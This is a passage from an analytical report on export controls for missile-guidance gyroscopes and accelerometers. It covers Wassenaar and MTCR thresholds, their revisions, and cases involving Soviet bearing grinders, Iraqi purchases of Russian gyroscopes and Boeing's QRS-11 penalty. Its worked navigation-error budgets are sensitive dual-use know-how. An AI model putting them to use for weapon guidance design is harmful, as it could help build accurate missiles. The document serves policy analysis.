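A drift figure means little without the conditions of measurement. Race Technology's *Gyroscopes* lists the gyroscopes in one of the company's IMUs at 6.25 degrees per hour for stability while running, but gives their bias repeatability from −40 to 85 degrees Celsius as 0.2 degrees per second, or 720 degrees per hour. Aceinna's *IMU Sensors* shows a similar gap for an accelerometer, with under 20 micro-g at constant temperature and under 5,000 micro-g as the temperature varies. An exporter who compared the 20 with Wassenaar's limit of 130 would conclude that the device needed a licence, and one who used the 5,000 would conclude that it didn't. Neither comparison is right, because the Wassenaar entry specifies stability over a year against a fixed calibration.

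The long periods suit weapons because a missile may sit in storage for months or years, and its crew may have no chance to recalibrate it before launch. An error that builds up slowly therefore matters as much as one that appears in flight. The three-minute test for fast gyroscopes presumably reflects their use in agile missiles with short flights. Drift limits also specify a 1 g environment, meaning normal gravity on the ground, because drift changes with the force on a gyroscope, especially a spinning-wheel one. The MTCR's drift figure is a "1 sigma" value, so roughly two-thirds of readings should fall within it.

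Both lists set a drift limit of 0.5 degrees per hour but define it differently. The MTCR sets no period, and its notes describe stability under a fixed operating condition. Wassenaar's limit for slow gyroscopes applies over a month, which is harder to meet, so a gyroscope can fall outside 7A002 and still meet the MTCR limit. National lists therefore include both limits. In the edition of the UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) in force from May, entry 7A102 covers missile-usable gyroscopes that drift by less than 0.5 degrees per hour and are not already in 7A002.

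### What has moved since 2008

The February edition of the *Commerce Control List* (2008), part of the US Export Administration Regulations, took its gyroscope and accelerometer entries from the same agreements. Comparing it with today's text shows which limits members were willing to relax.

| Limit | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gyroscope, drift over three minutes (degrees per hour) | 40 | 4 |
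| Fast gyroscope, random walk (degrees per square root of an hour) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Accelerometer above 15 g, bias (micro-g) | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Accelerometer above 15 g, scale factor (parts per million) | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Slow gyroscope, drift over a month (degrees per hour) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accelerometer up to 15 g, bias and scale factor | 130 | 130 |

A lower limit means fewer products need a licence. A fast gyroscope with a drift of 20 degrees per hour was on the list in 2008, but is now listed only if its random walk is low enough. Members also dropped two ruggedness tests from 7A003, one for inertial systems able to work above 10 g and one for north-finding equipment built to survive a 900 g shock while switched off.

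The control on star trackers, which find a vehicle's orientation from the stars, has widened instead. In 2008 the list covered trackers accurate to 5 seconds of arc. It now covers those accurate to 20, although the maker must now specify that accuracy for the tracker's whole lifetime.

Members made such changes in several rounds. For example, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) lists 7A001, 7A002 and 7A003 among 53 entries that the United States revised after one plenary.

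NovAtel's *IMU performance* gives specifications for three commercial IMUs that show the effect of the relaxation. All three can measure rotation of 1,000 degrees per second or more, so the limits for fast gyroscopes apply. One uses ring-laser gyroscopes with a bias of 5 degrees per hour and accelerometers with a bias of 2,000 micro-g. Both kinds of sensor were on the list under the 2008 limits but no longer are. The other two IMUs drift by 1 degree per hour and remain on the list. The published specifications don't include results from the three-minute or one-year tests, so a formal classification could come out differently. None of the three is accurate enough to fall under the MTCR's gyroscope limit.

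The MTCR figures have moved less. *Navigation Equipment*, which predates the 2008 list, already gives 0.5 degrees per hour for gyroscopes. Its accelerometer limit was a smallest detectable acceleration of 0.05 g or a linearity error within 0.25 per cent, which the partners had replaced with the present bias and scale factor limits by 2008. They kept some other numbers but changed the definitions. Drift used to mean any deviation of the output from its correct value, and it now means only the part of the output that does not depend on rotation, which excludes errors that grow with the rate of turn. Murphy (2019) reports that the partners' October 2019 meeting in Auckland changed the accuracy parameters for missile guidance and navigation. The limits of 3.33 per cent and 200 metres are the same in 2008 and 2024, so the partners probably changed how accuracy is measured.

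They also narrowed the entry for inertial measurement units (IMUs). It once covered "inertial or other equipment" containing a listed sensor, including stabilised camera mounts and gravity meters. It now covers only equipment that determines or holds a heading or position.

### A flight without outside fixes

Consider a cruise vehicle in level flight that starts out knowing its position, speed and tilt exactly and then receives no outside signal. One gyroscope drifts at a steady rate ω, in radians per second. After a time t the tilt is ωt and the false sideways acceleration is gωt. Adding that up over time gives a speed error of ½gωt², and adding it up again gives the position error:

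position error = (1/6) × g × ω × t³

If a gyroscope drifts half a degree per hour, then after ten minutes the computer's estimate of level is off by only 0.08 degrees, but its estimates of speed and position are off by about 4 metres per second and 860 metres. The error is proportional to the drift, so a gyroscope that drifts 10 degrees per hour gives a position error of about 17 kilometres.

An accelerometer with bias b causes a position error of ½bt² after time t. At the MTCR limit of 1,250 micro-g, this error reaches 2.2 kilometres after ten minutes, more than twice the error from the gyroscope at its own limit. The gyroscope's error grows faster and overtakes the accelerometer's after roughly 25 minutes.

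| Sensor error | After 1 minute | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope, 0.5 degrees per hour | 0.9 m | 23 m | 860 m |
| Gyroscope, 4 degrees per hour | 7 m | 185 m | 6.8 km |
| Gyroscope, 10 degrees per hour | 17 m | 460 m | 17 km |
| Accelerometer, 130 micro-g | 2 m | 21 m | 230 m |
| Accelerometer, 1,250 micro-g | 22 m | 200 m | 2.2 km |

The middle column relates to Wassenaar's three-minute test. A fast gyroscope and a high-g accelerometer at their present limits each produce an error of about 200 metres in that time. At the 2008 limits, the errors would have been 1.85 kilometres for the gyroscope and about 800 metres for the accelerometer, so the older limits covered sensors of little use in a missile that steered by them alone.

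These formulas hold only for flights much shorter than 84 minutes. As the calculated position moves away from the true one around the curved Earth, the calculated direction of gravity changes too, and the mismatch pushes the calculated position back. Errors therefore swing with a period of 84 minutes, like a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius. For the gyroscope term, the short formula overstates the error by about 3 per cent at ten minutes and by more than a quarter at half an hour, and at 84 minutes it gives over six times the true error.

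On longer flights, a steady gyroscope drift of one degree per hour adds, on average, about 60 nautical miles of position error per hour. Entry 7A003's limit for aircraft, 0.8 nautical miles per hour, therefore implies gyroscopes that drift by about 0.013 degrees per hour. The MTCR's drift limit is nearly forty times looser. It would be a poor limit for an airliner crossing an ocean without satellite navigation, but it makes more sense for a flight lasting minutes.

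On an unaided 300-kilometre flight, sensors at the MTCR limits are about accurate enough to meet the regime's own definition of a guidance set. At 900 kilometres per hour, the flight takes 20 minutes. In that time, a gyroscope at the limit adds about 6 kilometres of error and an accelerometer at the limit about 7, allowing for the Earth's curvature. If the two errors are independent, they combine to between 9 and 10 kilometres, close to the 10-kilometre accuracy that defines a guidance set. The annex doesn't explain how the partners chose the figures, and a different speed would give a different result.

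### The same flight with satellite fixes or a camera

A vehicle with poor inertial sensors can still navigate accurately if an ordinary satellite receiver supplies its position every second, because the sensors only have to track its movement between fixes. In one second, a gyroscope that drifts by 10 degrees per hour adds less than a tenth of a millimetre to the position error, and accelerometers with a bias of 2,000 micro-g add about a centimetre. The vehicle's position is therefore as accurate as the receiver's, typically within a few metres, and a better gyroscope would hardly change it. Even a consumer gyroscope that drifts by 100 degrees per hour adds less than a millimetre between fixes.

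Sensor precision matters again when the signal fails. If jamming blocks the receiver for the last minute of the flight, the low-grade gyroscope adds 17 metres of error and the accelerometer 35, for a combined error of about 40 metres. After two minutes of jamming, the combined error is about 200 metres. With no position fixes during the full ten-minute flight, it would exceed 17 kilometres.

These figures leave out two opposing effects. The vehicle enters the jammed stretch with some error already in its speed and tilt, and a tilt error of 0.05 degrees alone would add about 15 metres of position error in a minute. But while fixes were still arriving, the Kalman filter estimated much of the drift and bias and subtracted it, so the remaining errors are usually well below the sensor's rated ones.

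A camera can replace the satellite signal. Software matches the camera's view of the ground to stored images or a terrain map to compute a position. With a match every two minutes, the position estimate from the same poor sensors would drift by up to 200 metres between matches, and each match would restore it to the accuracy of the map. Radio jamming does not affect this method, but cloud, darkness or featureless ground can.

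According to *Navigation Equipment*, cruise missiles that needed less accuracy were already using chip-scale accelerometers when those sensors were at the low end of performance.

### Controls on the aids

The lists also cover some substitutes for precise sensors, but only when they are made for particular uses. MTCR Item 11 includes terrain- and image-matching equipment designed or modified for a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Item 9 includes software that combines inertial and outside measurements, if it is designed or modified for one of the listed navigation or flight instrument systems. It mentions Kalman filtering, which is textbook mathematics, as a common form of this software. The exemption for published and mass-market software applies here too.

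Exporters need a licence under Wassenaar software entry 7D002 for the source code that operates any inertial navigation equipment, even equipment too inaccurate for 7A003. Entry 7D003 covers software designed or modified to raise a system to 7A003's accuracy, and source code that does so by continuously combining heading data with satellite positions, Doppler speed measurements or stored maps. These entries can slow the transfer of good code, but they can't stop a competent team from writing its own, because writing a program at home isn't an export.

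For hardware, Wassenaar mostly rates how a system performs without outside aids. The limits for complete systems in 7A003 apply to position "without the use of" outside references. A system with a built-in satellite receiver is controlled if its error stays under 10 metres for up to four minutes after it loses the signal. By the formulas above, an uncorrected system would need a gyroscope that drifts by no more than about 0.09 degrees per hour and accelerometers accurate to about 35 micro-g. The entry doesn't cover a cheap unit that is accurate to 2 metres under an open sky but very inaccurate after four minutes of jamming. That is defensible, since any rule on aided accuracy would cover every phone.

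Both lists also cover resistance to jamming. A satellite receiver comes under Wassenaar's 7A005 if it uses an adaptive antenna, which steers a blind spot towards the jammer, or can decrypt signals reserved for governments. Simpler receivers that only switch between several antennas are exempt. The MTCR has similar entries for airborne receivers and also sets a speed threshold.

### How good a method is a threshold?

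A numerical limit simplifies licensing because officials can apply it without judging the buyer's intentions, and an official in another country can reach the same answer from the same documents. The drift limits also cover a new type of gyroscope from the day it goes on sale. The 0.5-degree limit has a physical basis, since a gyroscope much worse than that makes it hard to hit a small target after ten minutes of unaided flight.

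But the limit applies to the maker's rating, which is partly a commercial choice. The MTCR entry refers to "rated" drift, and several others to what an instrument is "specified" to do. A batch of gyroscopes sold at 1 degree per hour may include some that do better than 0.5, and a buyer with the right laboratory could pick them out. According to *Navigation Equipment*, exhaustive testing accounts for much of what makes an instrument good enough for missile guidance, and much of its cost. This is one reason to license the test machines as well, since a buyer without them will find it harder to turn ordinary gyroscopes into good ones. Item 9 covers turntables that rotate a sensor at precisely known rates, tables that position it to within 5 seconds of arc, and centrifuges that apply more than 100 g.

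A fixed limit can also become outdated in two ways. As industry learns to make better sensors cheaply, the limit covers more and more civilian products, and governments either license them all or relax it, as Wassenaar did with fast gyroscopes. Satellite receivers and software also let weapons work with lower-quality sensors, so more and more of the sensors outside the controls are good enough for a weapon. Relaxing the limit to free civilian products therefore also frees more sensors that weapons can use.

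Tightening the drift limit would not help much either. To catch the poor sensors in the worked example, governments would have to list gyroscopes that drift 10 degrees per hour, which VectorNav classes as industrial grade. A drone builder could then switch to consumer parts that drift 100 degrees per hour and lose almost no accuracy while the satellite signal lasted. No drift limit can separate a cheap satellite-guided weapon from a farm drone, because the weapon gets its accuracy from the satellite signal rather than the gyroscope. Limits on infrared detectors and AI chips also rate individual components, and raise the same question of what a buyer can do with many weaker parts or better software.

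A list could rate the finished system instead of its sensors, but it must then define which systems count. Entries that do this, such as the one for integrated navigation systems, depend on whether the product was designed or modified for a missile. That is a judgement about purpose, which people can seldom make from a data sheet, and an autopilot sold for mapping can steer a weapon without modification. The sensor thresholds remain useful mainly where outside position fixes are unavailable or a defender can block them, and for long-range ballistic missiles, which must get their course right in the few minutes their engines burn.

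## What did controls on gyroscopes and guidance parts achieve, and at what cost?

Controls on precise gyroscopes can delay a ballistic missile, make it more expensive or less accurate, or prevent it altogether. In the known cases, they often caused delays and raised costs but very rarely prevented a missile. They also hampered legitimate trade, most visibly in a long dispute over an airliner sensor worth less than $2,000.

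### Grinding machines for the Soviet Union

The wheel of a spinning-wheel gyroscope turns on tiny ball bearings. Roughness or uneven wear in the bearings pushes the wheel's axis off line, which makes the reading drift, so manufacturers grind the tracks in which the balls roll to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. In August 1972 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to the Soviet Union of 168 machines for this work, made by the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont. A Soviet newspaper later put the price at $75,000 each, which would make the order worth about $12.6 million. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981) examined the sale for the Pentagon's research agency.

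GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that all the officials who handled the application knew the machines would probably ease Soviet military shortages of precision bearings. Commerce had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961 because the bearings could go into strategic weapons. Four months before the 1972 approval, the committee of departments that reviewed such sales unanimously recommended refusal, and the White House received that advice just before President Nixon left for Moscow.

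After the trip, the government reopened the question on the ground of foreign availability, the argument that the Soviet Union could buy comparable machines from a supplier outside the controls. A recent attempt to control the machines through CoCom, the Western export control committee, had failed. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing maker that had reportedly sold both bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. The technician watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and concluded they were comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without considering whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling. Nixon's trade policy ruled out the foreign availability argument for any export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware, but the US committee reversed itself without much discussion and Commerce issued the licences.

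Less than a year after the approval, the Soviet Union began test flights of missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, was among those who blamed the sale. Critics said the Soviet Union could not have put the new missiles into production without the American machines.

A factory could hardly have installed the grinders, ground the bearings, built the gyroscopes and fitted them to a new missile in time for those flights. By 1981 the intelligence agencies' official view was that the grinders had arrived too late to play a crucial part. The Soviet Union already owned similar machines from other countries, and the American ones were no longer the most precise on the market, since some American firms were using Japanese grinders.

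The critics had a better case on quantity. Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1976 that Soviet missiles had carried reasonably good gyroscopes and accelerometers before the sale. Making enough of them was harder. He thought one new missile, the SS-19, would alone take up the full capacity of a fairly large national industry. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* also lists machines for making precision instrument bearings, because the accuracy of missile guidance depends largely on the quality of its bearings. But the agency's reasoning applies as much to the Swiss and Japanese machines as to the Vermont ones.

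The 1961 refusal to sell grinders to the Soviet Union made accurate bearings scarce and expensive there, but it did not cap the accuracy of the best Soviet missiles. Soviet factories in the 1960s relied on highly skilled workers who finished bearings largely by hand, and on inspectors who rejected a large share of the output. American makers had the same problem to a lesser degree. According to Speaker, they rejected about nine out of ten bearing sets to find the best. If a Soviet factory had to reject 49 sets out of 50, each good set would have taken five times as much work as an American one but would have been just as good. The military could take the best bearings first, so the shortage probably hurt civilian users most. Gustafson suspects that civilian users also gained most when foreign machines arrived.

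Within a few years the Soviet Union no longer needed to import high-precision grinders. The account comes mainly from Soviet newspapers celebrating a success, and Gustafson treats it with some caution. The Il'ich factory in Leningrad had tried to build such grinders in the late 1950s and failed. Around 1970 the government summoned its managers to Moscow, and in 1971 it decided, somewhat tentatively, to try again. By about 1974 the factory could show a visiting commission two Bryant machines, two exact copies and two machines of its own design, and all six passed the test. It built ten more by hand in 1975 and 1976. By 1977 it had made 53 of the new machines, and with a second factory's help, output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979. Soviet sources claimed that the grinders worked to closer tolerances than Western ones.

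American controls were probably not the main reason the Soviet Union decided to make its own grinders. One newspaper did complain that Bryant could stop selling at any time for political reasons, but the first decision dates from 1971, when relations with the United States were improving and trade was about to expand. Gustafson puts more weight on the rapid growth of Soviet demand for the bearings and on the hard currency spent on imports. The controls probably caused some delay and extra cost between 1961 and 1972, but even a reliable American supply would probably not have kept the Soviet Union dependent for long.

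### Submarine-missile gyroscopes for Iraq

The Iraqi case involved finished instruments, much better than those in Iraq's own missiles. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from acquiring missiles with a range above 150 kilometres or major parts for them, and sent inspectors from the UN Special Commission to enforce the ban. On 10 November 1995 the Jordanian government, acting on an intelligence tip, seized 120 gyroscopes and 120 accelerometers on their way to Baghdad. In December, Iraqi divers directed by the commission pulled about 210 more instruments and components out of the Tigris. The instruments had come from dismantled Russian SS-N-18s, submarine-launched missiles that can deliver nuclear warheads more than 6,400 kilometres away.

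Orlov and Potter (1998), in *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros*, traced the purchase to Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman who went to Moscow in September 1993 to look for parts for Iraq's Scud missiles. In Sergeyev Posad, an hour's drive away, he found an institute that was dismantling missiles. It agreed to supply about 80 sets of guidance instruments, each with three gyroscopes, three accelerometers and several smaller parts. The institute first sold them to a front company in the same town, a domestic sale that needed no export licence. The shipment then passed through a Moscow airport as "micromotors", and a scheduled airline flew it to Amman.

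Gharbiya promised the institute $120,000, or about $1,500 for each set of instruments that had once guided a nuclear missile. The sellers never received that sum, according to *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* (Orlov, 1998). An Iraqi missile centre had meanwhile agreed to pay Gharbiya $3.9 million if he could deliver particular missile technology, including guidance instruments. The $3.9 million covered more than the gyroscopes, so the difference between the two sums overstates his margin on them, but Iraq was clearly paying far more than a lawful buyer would have.

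Licensing officials stopped none of this. The shipment failed because of the tip to Jordan and a defection. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, fled the country on 8 August 1995, and a week later an Iraqi official ordered at least some of the instruments already in Baghdad thrown into the river. Orlov and Potter count 240 gyroscopes and 240 accelerometers that reached Amman. Subtracting those seized or recovered leaves 87 gyroscopes and 94 accelerometers unaccounted for, enough for about 30 missiles. Orlov and Potter could not establish what happened to the machinery that Gharbiya appears to have bought to make more of the instruments.

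The instruments may have been less useful than they sound. Russian experts examined six and found that careless dismantling had ruined four and river water had ruined the other two. Orlov infers that a third of the shipment might have worked, but six instruments are too few to support an estimate. Orlov and Potter think that some, if not most, worked before Iraq dumped them, because Iraq had insisted that a Moscow guidance factory test samples before shipment. By one account, Kamel complained that they were far more advanced than anything Iraq could use in a Scud. To use them, Iraq would also have needed a stabilised platform to hold three gyroscopes at right angles, the documentation, and technical support.

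Russian law did little to discourage the next seller. Russia was by then a partner in the MTCR and had matching regulations, but the investigation ended in February 1998 without a prosecution because the authorities reasoned that the institute had been selling scrap metal. A new criminal code, in force since January 1997, also contained no explicit penalty for exporting missile parts, and until November 1997 no Russian law punished a breach of the UN embargo on Iraq. Orlov and Potter argue that prosecutors could still have used an article on false customs declarations, which carried up to seven years in prison, and that officials who wanted to do so gave in to pressure from above. In 1998 the press reported another Iraqi agreement with a Russian company, for more than 100 accelerometers.

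Iraq got no working missile from two years of effort, so this case counts as prevention, or at least a long delay. That result depended on a nearly complete embargo, foreign intelligence, and inspectors who could order a search of a river in Baghdad. Ordinary export controls have none of these, and Western parts still turn up in Russian and Iranian weapons.

### Argentina and India

Argentina is where the MTCR came closest to stopping a missile by its own influence. In the 1980s, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq developed the Condor II missile with help from European companies. It was designed to carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometres, which put it in the regime's most restricted category. Under American pressure, President Carlos Menem's government announced in 1991 that it was ending the project, and Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993.

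Export licences for gyroscopes were only part of the reason Argentina gave up its Condor II missile. Refusals by foreign suppliers made the missile more expensive and slowed it down, but Argentina was also in deep financial trouble, and its new government wanted good relations with the United States. The Missile Technology Control Regime helped by giving American diplomats an agreed standard to cite and by offering Argentina membership once it had given up the missile. A government that cared more about the missile than about relations with the United States might have continued.

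India kept developing missiles despite the controls. It had begun its missile programme in 1983, four years before the MTCR existed, and first launched its Agni missile in 1989. Foreign governments restricted what it could buy, and its defence laboratories built their own inertial systems, including one with ring-laser gyroscopes for the long-range Agni-V, which first flew in 2012. Gharbiya, defending himself to his lawyers, claimed that India had been able to import finished instruments for its missile projects but not the process for making them. His claim is weak evidence because he had a motive to make his own trade look normal, but it fits what India then had to develop for itself.

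Denial probably delayed India's missile program by years and made it more expensive, but nobody can say by how much, since India would have needed time to build a missile industry anyway. Its early missiles may well have been less accurate than they would have been with foreign instruments. Denial did not prevent India from building long-range missiles. By the time India joined the MTCR in 2016, foreign licensing officers could no longer hold back its guidance industry, and the other members now depend on India to refuse the same technology to others.

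### How much of accuracy is unwritten skill?

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of American and Soviet missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that missiles became accurate through decades of work by a network of engineers, laboratories, companies, armed services and test programmes, not because technology naturally improves. Much of what such people know is unwritten. Technicians learn by practice, not from drawings, how hard to press, which batch of metal to distrust and what a bad bearing feels like. If MacKenzie is right, a country that acquires a few hundred excellent gyroscopes still lacks most of what it needs for an accurate missile.

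In the late 1960s the president of Bryant toured the workshops of the Il'ich factory. According to the Leningrad newspaper, he offered the Soviet engineers drawings of all his machines, saying that "you would gain nothing" from them with such equipment, materials and personnel. The factory did lack the skill at the time, but by about 1974 it had made exact copies of two of his machines. Moving from a few handmade machines to regular series production was harder, and most Soviet innovations of the period stopped at that stage. The factory succeeded after the government brought in research institutes for abrasives and measurement, provided extra money and excused it from some of its other work. That took less than ten years. The lack of unwritten skill delayed the Soviet Union considerably longer than the lack of any particular machine, but money and persistence overcame it.

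Gustafson qualifies MacKenzie's argument. When a country is already strong in a field, the most valuable thing it can learn from abroad may be that something works. This was apparently the main help the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet designers of the hydrogen bomb. Export controls can't stop that kind of learning. They are more effective against a country that wants a technology but doesn't yet have the engineers to develop it.

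Iraq fits that description, and its buyers seem to have understood the problem. A delegation of Iraqi missile experts that visited Moscow in November 1994 negotiated for training and technology as well as parts. The guidance factory that later tested the gyroscope samples agreed to supply manufacturing equipment and to send experts to Baghdad to certify it and train the staff. A rocket-engine maker agreed to transfer the complete technology for two engines, provide training and take part in a joint design project. Orlov and Potter could not establish whether any of the guidance factory's technicians went to Iraq. If none did, MacKenzie's argument suggests that the missing gyroscopes were of little use to Iraq, but this is unknown because Iraq never had the chance to build a missile around them.

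In 1976 a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, recommended that export controls put design and manufacturing know-how before finished products. It considered training programmes and factories delivered ready to run much more dangerous than trade fairs or sales of finished goods. The panel no longer hoped to keep technology from the Soviet Union indefinitely, so it proposed protecting the American lead for as long as possible. Congress adopted the approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979.

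Officials had trouble listing what to control. The Pentagon's first attempt, in October 1980, named dozens of broad techniques, including videodisk recording and polymeric materials. Gustafson judged that the whole Commerce Department would have been too small to administer it. Officials can use a performance threshold to separate one gyroscope from another, but they have no equivalent measure of an engineer's knowledge. Because skill is hard to license and takes years to build, it probably protects a lead better than a licence does, but it does so with or without a control policy.

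### The QRS-11: an airliner sensor on the arms list

The costs of the controls are easier to document, because companies complain and governments publish the penalties they impose. The most famous case concerns the QRS-11, a gyroscope about 2.5 centimetres across and weighing 57 grams, made in Concord, California. It measures rotation with a vibrating piece of quartz. Its makers designed it for military use, and it went into the guidance system of the Maverick, an air-to-ground missile. Civil aircraft makers used it too. Arms Control Wonk's *BOING! State Department May Hit Boeing for 47 LARGE* (2005) reports that Boeing's airliners carried it in a backup instrument that shows pilots the horizon if the main display fails, with three sensors in each instrument box. By 2006, more than 80 per cent of the sensors reportedly went to commercial uses, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006).

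On 30 July 1993 the State Department, which administers the Munitions List, ruled that the sensor had significant military utility and belonged on the list. Unlike the drift limits on dual-use gyroscopes, this ruling depended on what the sensor was for, so its civilian uses did not change its status. Under the State Department's reading of its rules, the backup instrument containing the sensor became a military item, and so did the airliner carrying the instrument.

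Boeing disagreed. Its lawyers advised that the State Department had no jurisdiction over a commercial aircraft, which they believed came under the Commerce Department's milder rules. Between 2000 and 2003 the company exported 94 jets with the sensor on board without State Department licences, including 19 to China, to which American law forbids exports of military items. It continued even after the State Department told it to stop. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine*, Boeing's executives also argued that an enemy who wanted the sensor had easier ways to get it than buying a $60 million jet and taking the flight box apart.

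The dispute became urgent in the autumn of 2003, when two Boeing 737s were ready for delivery to China. Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, asked for help, and President Bush signed a waiver at the last minute. In January 2004 the State Department removed the sensor from the Munitions List when it was built into a commercial backup instrument or exported solely to be built into one. Sensors sold separately stayed on the list. Rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004), in force from 9 February, placed those instruments and the aircraft carrying them under the Commerce Department.

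Boeing was still liable for violations before the change. By 2005 the State Department had drafted charges for 94 violations, and it later added false statements and misrepresentation of facts to the complaint. In a settlement dated 28 March 2006, Boeing paid $15 million, one of the largest penalties to that date under the Arms Export Control Act. The maximum was $43 million. Boeing also had to accept an outside compliance officer for two years, appoint a senior manager for compliance and pay for an independent audit. It acknowledged that the State Department has the authority to decide what counts as a defence item.

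Two suppliers, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, also agreed to a settlement, of $7 million, over products containing the sensor (Learn Export Compliance, *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties*, 2006). The State Department alleged that they had exported the products illegally and had left material facts out of a request for a ruling on which department had jurisdiction. Companies normally use such requests to get commercial products off the Munitions List.

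Boeing's $15 million penalty works out at about $160,000 per aircraft, while each instrument box held at most $6,000 worth of sensors. The danger involved hardly justifies that amount, and the charges as reported did not accuse anyone of removing a sensor from a jet. The penalty makes most sense as a punishment for defying the State Department's instruction. Boeing had already settled three cases of alleged export violations, two of them its own and one inherited from a company it had bought. Export controls would not restrain much if a large exporter could overrule the regulator on its lawyers' advice. But the department could have made the same point by enforcing a rule with some military value.

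The exemption took years to settle. It first covered only backup instruments, and in June 2007 the State Department's *Amendment of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2007) extended it to primary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) issued matching rules that November. According to Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips*, the first version also left out other quartz sensors. The State Department was willing to release them if the Commerce Department accepted jurisdiction, but Commerce had written its new entry for the QRS-11 alone. In February 2016, more than 22 years after the ruling that made the QRS-11 a military item, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) proposed to drop the special controls on the sensor inside civil aircraft as no longer warranted.

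### The see-through rule and its side effects

The see-through rule made a 737 a military item. Under this rule, a product that contains any part on the Munitions List needs the State Department's approval, however small the part's share of the product's value. The rule also covers resale, so a foreign airline would have needed American permission to sell its used jet to an airline in a third country.

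Under dual-use controls, by contrast, the Commerce Department ignores American parts in a foreign-made product for most destinations if the controlled ones make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. A foreign airliner priced at $60 million could contain $15 million worth of controlled American parts before it came under American control, and three QRS-11 sensors account for only about 0.01 per cent of its price. The MTCR exempts navigation instruments built into crewed aircraft. The 2004 compromise was stricter than either rule. It denied the usual allowance to foreign products containing the QRS-11, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its summary, so even one sensor kept a foreign aircraft under the Commerce Department's rules.

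Without the see-through rule, a buyer who could not get a licence for a sensor could order a finished product and take the sensor out. How likely this is depends on the product's price and how hard the part is to remove. Nobody would buy a jet to get three small gyroscopes, but a buyer might well order a few hundred $5,000 survey instruments if each contained a sensor suitable for a missile. Spare parts fall awkwardly between these cases, because an airline needs them in quantity and they arrive separately from the aircraft. The State Department's rule made none of these distinctions and treated the 737 the same as the box of sensors.

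Critics reply that foreign manufacturers protect themselves by designing American parts out. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a finished $60 million aircraft waiting for a licence costs its maker about $8,200 a day, which is more than the price of all three sensors in the instrument. A foreign manufacturer would rationally pay double for a non-American sensor, or accept a slightly worse one, to avoid the risk of delay for the whole life of the aircraft. Aircraft makers can't replace certified instruments quickly, so American suppliers lose sales only with the next generation of products, years after the ruling that caused the loss.

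The US government came to accept this reasoning. When it began to reform its export controls in 2009, one stated aim was to reduce the incentive for foreign manufacturers "to design out and avoid U.S.-origin content and services". The reform moved many of the less sensitive military parts from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The 25 per cent allowance applies to parts on that list, except in products going to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Any amount of such parts brings those products under control, so the see-through principle still applied to the destination that had worried the State Department most.

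Evidence about the size of the effect is weaker. Many of the 60 public comments on a related proposal in 2015 warned that stricter rules would put American companies and research institutions at a disadvantage, and said that foreign suppliers already sold many of the same items. The companies that commented stood to gain from looser rules, and when a manufacturer chooses a French or Japanese sensor instead, there is no licence application to count. Still, that choice must be common where good substitutes exist. Buyers of infrared cameras gained that option once Chinese makers improved. According to Cromer (2026) in Just Security, India is now hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because American export policy has become less predictable.

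Designing out also weakens the controls themselves. The US government can veto the sale of a foreign instrument to a third country as long as the instrument contains an American sensor. Once the manufacturer switches to another supplier, the government loses that veto and may not learn who buys the instrument. The see-through rule therefore gives the United States the most control over foreign products in the short run, but over time it encourages manufacturers to replace American parts, unless American companies are the only source.

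## Why did controls on infrared cameras give way?

The United States relaxed its controls on uncooled infrared cameras mainly because European, Japanese and then Chinese companies sold comparable cameras under looser rules. In 2009 it dropped most licence requirements for smaller cameras sold to civilian buyers in friendly countries, and in 2024 it did the same for sales to those countries' armed forces. It kept the requirements for focal plane arrays, the detectors inside the cameras, and for most cooled equipment.

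### A licence for every country but Canada

From 1994, American companies needed a licence to export thermal cameras anywhere except Canada, according to *Thermal Imaging Camera Reporting*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's justification for a new reporting duty. Officials worried that terrorists or hostile states could use civilian cameras to see in the dark. Meanwhile, civilian uses multiplied. Electricians used the cameras to look for overheating parts, firefighters to search smoke-filled buildings, and China to check travellers for fever during the SARS outbreak.

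The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Thermal Imaging Industry Brief* summarises a US Army-supported survey of American manufacturers. Between 2001 and 2005 the commercial market for imaging products and sensors grew by more than 55 per cent. American exports of these products rose from $280 million to $462 million, but exports of uncooled thermal cameras fell by about 64 per cent. Manufacturers blamed the licences, and major firms said they had moved production abroad or were considering it. In fiscal year 2005 the Commerce Department issued more licences for thermal cameras than for anything else, and 67 per cent of the licences it approved from 2001 to 2005 were for the European Union and Japan. Officials were therefore spending most of their effort approving sales to allies, who could buy a European or Japanese camera without the wait.

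The 64 per cent figure came from companies that wanted looser rules. Still, one category collapsed while the total rose, which suggests a cause specific to uncooled cameras. That cause could be licensing or cheaper foreign models.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department proposed relaxing the controls, but the Defense Department disagreed, and the two did not settle the matter until 16 January 2009.

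### Five Chinese companies

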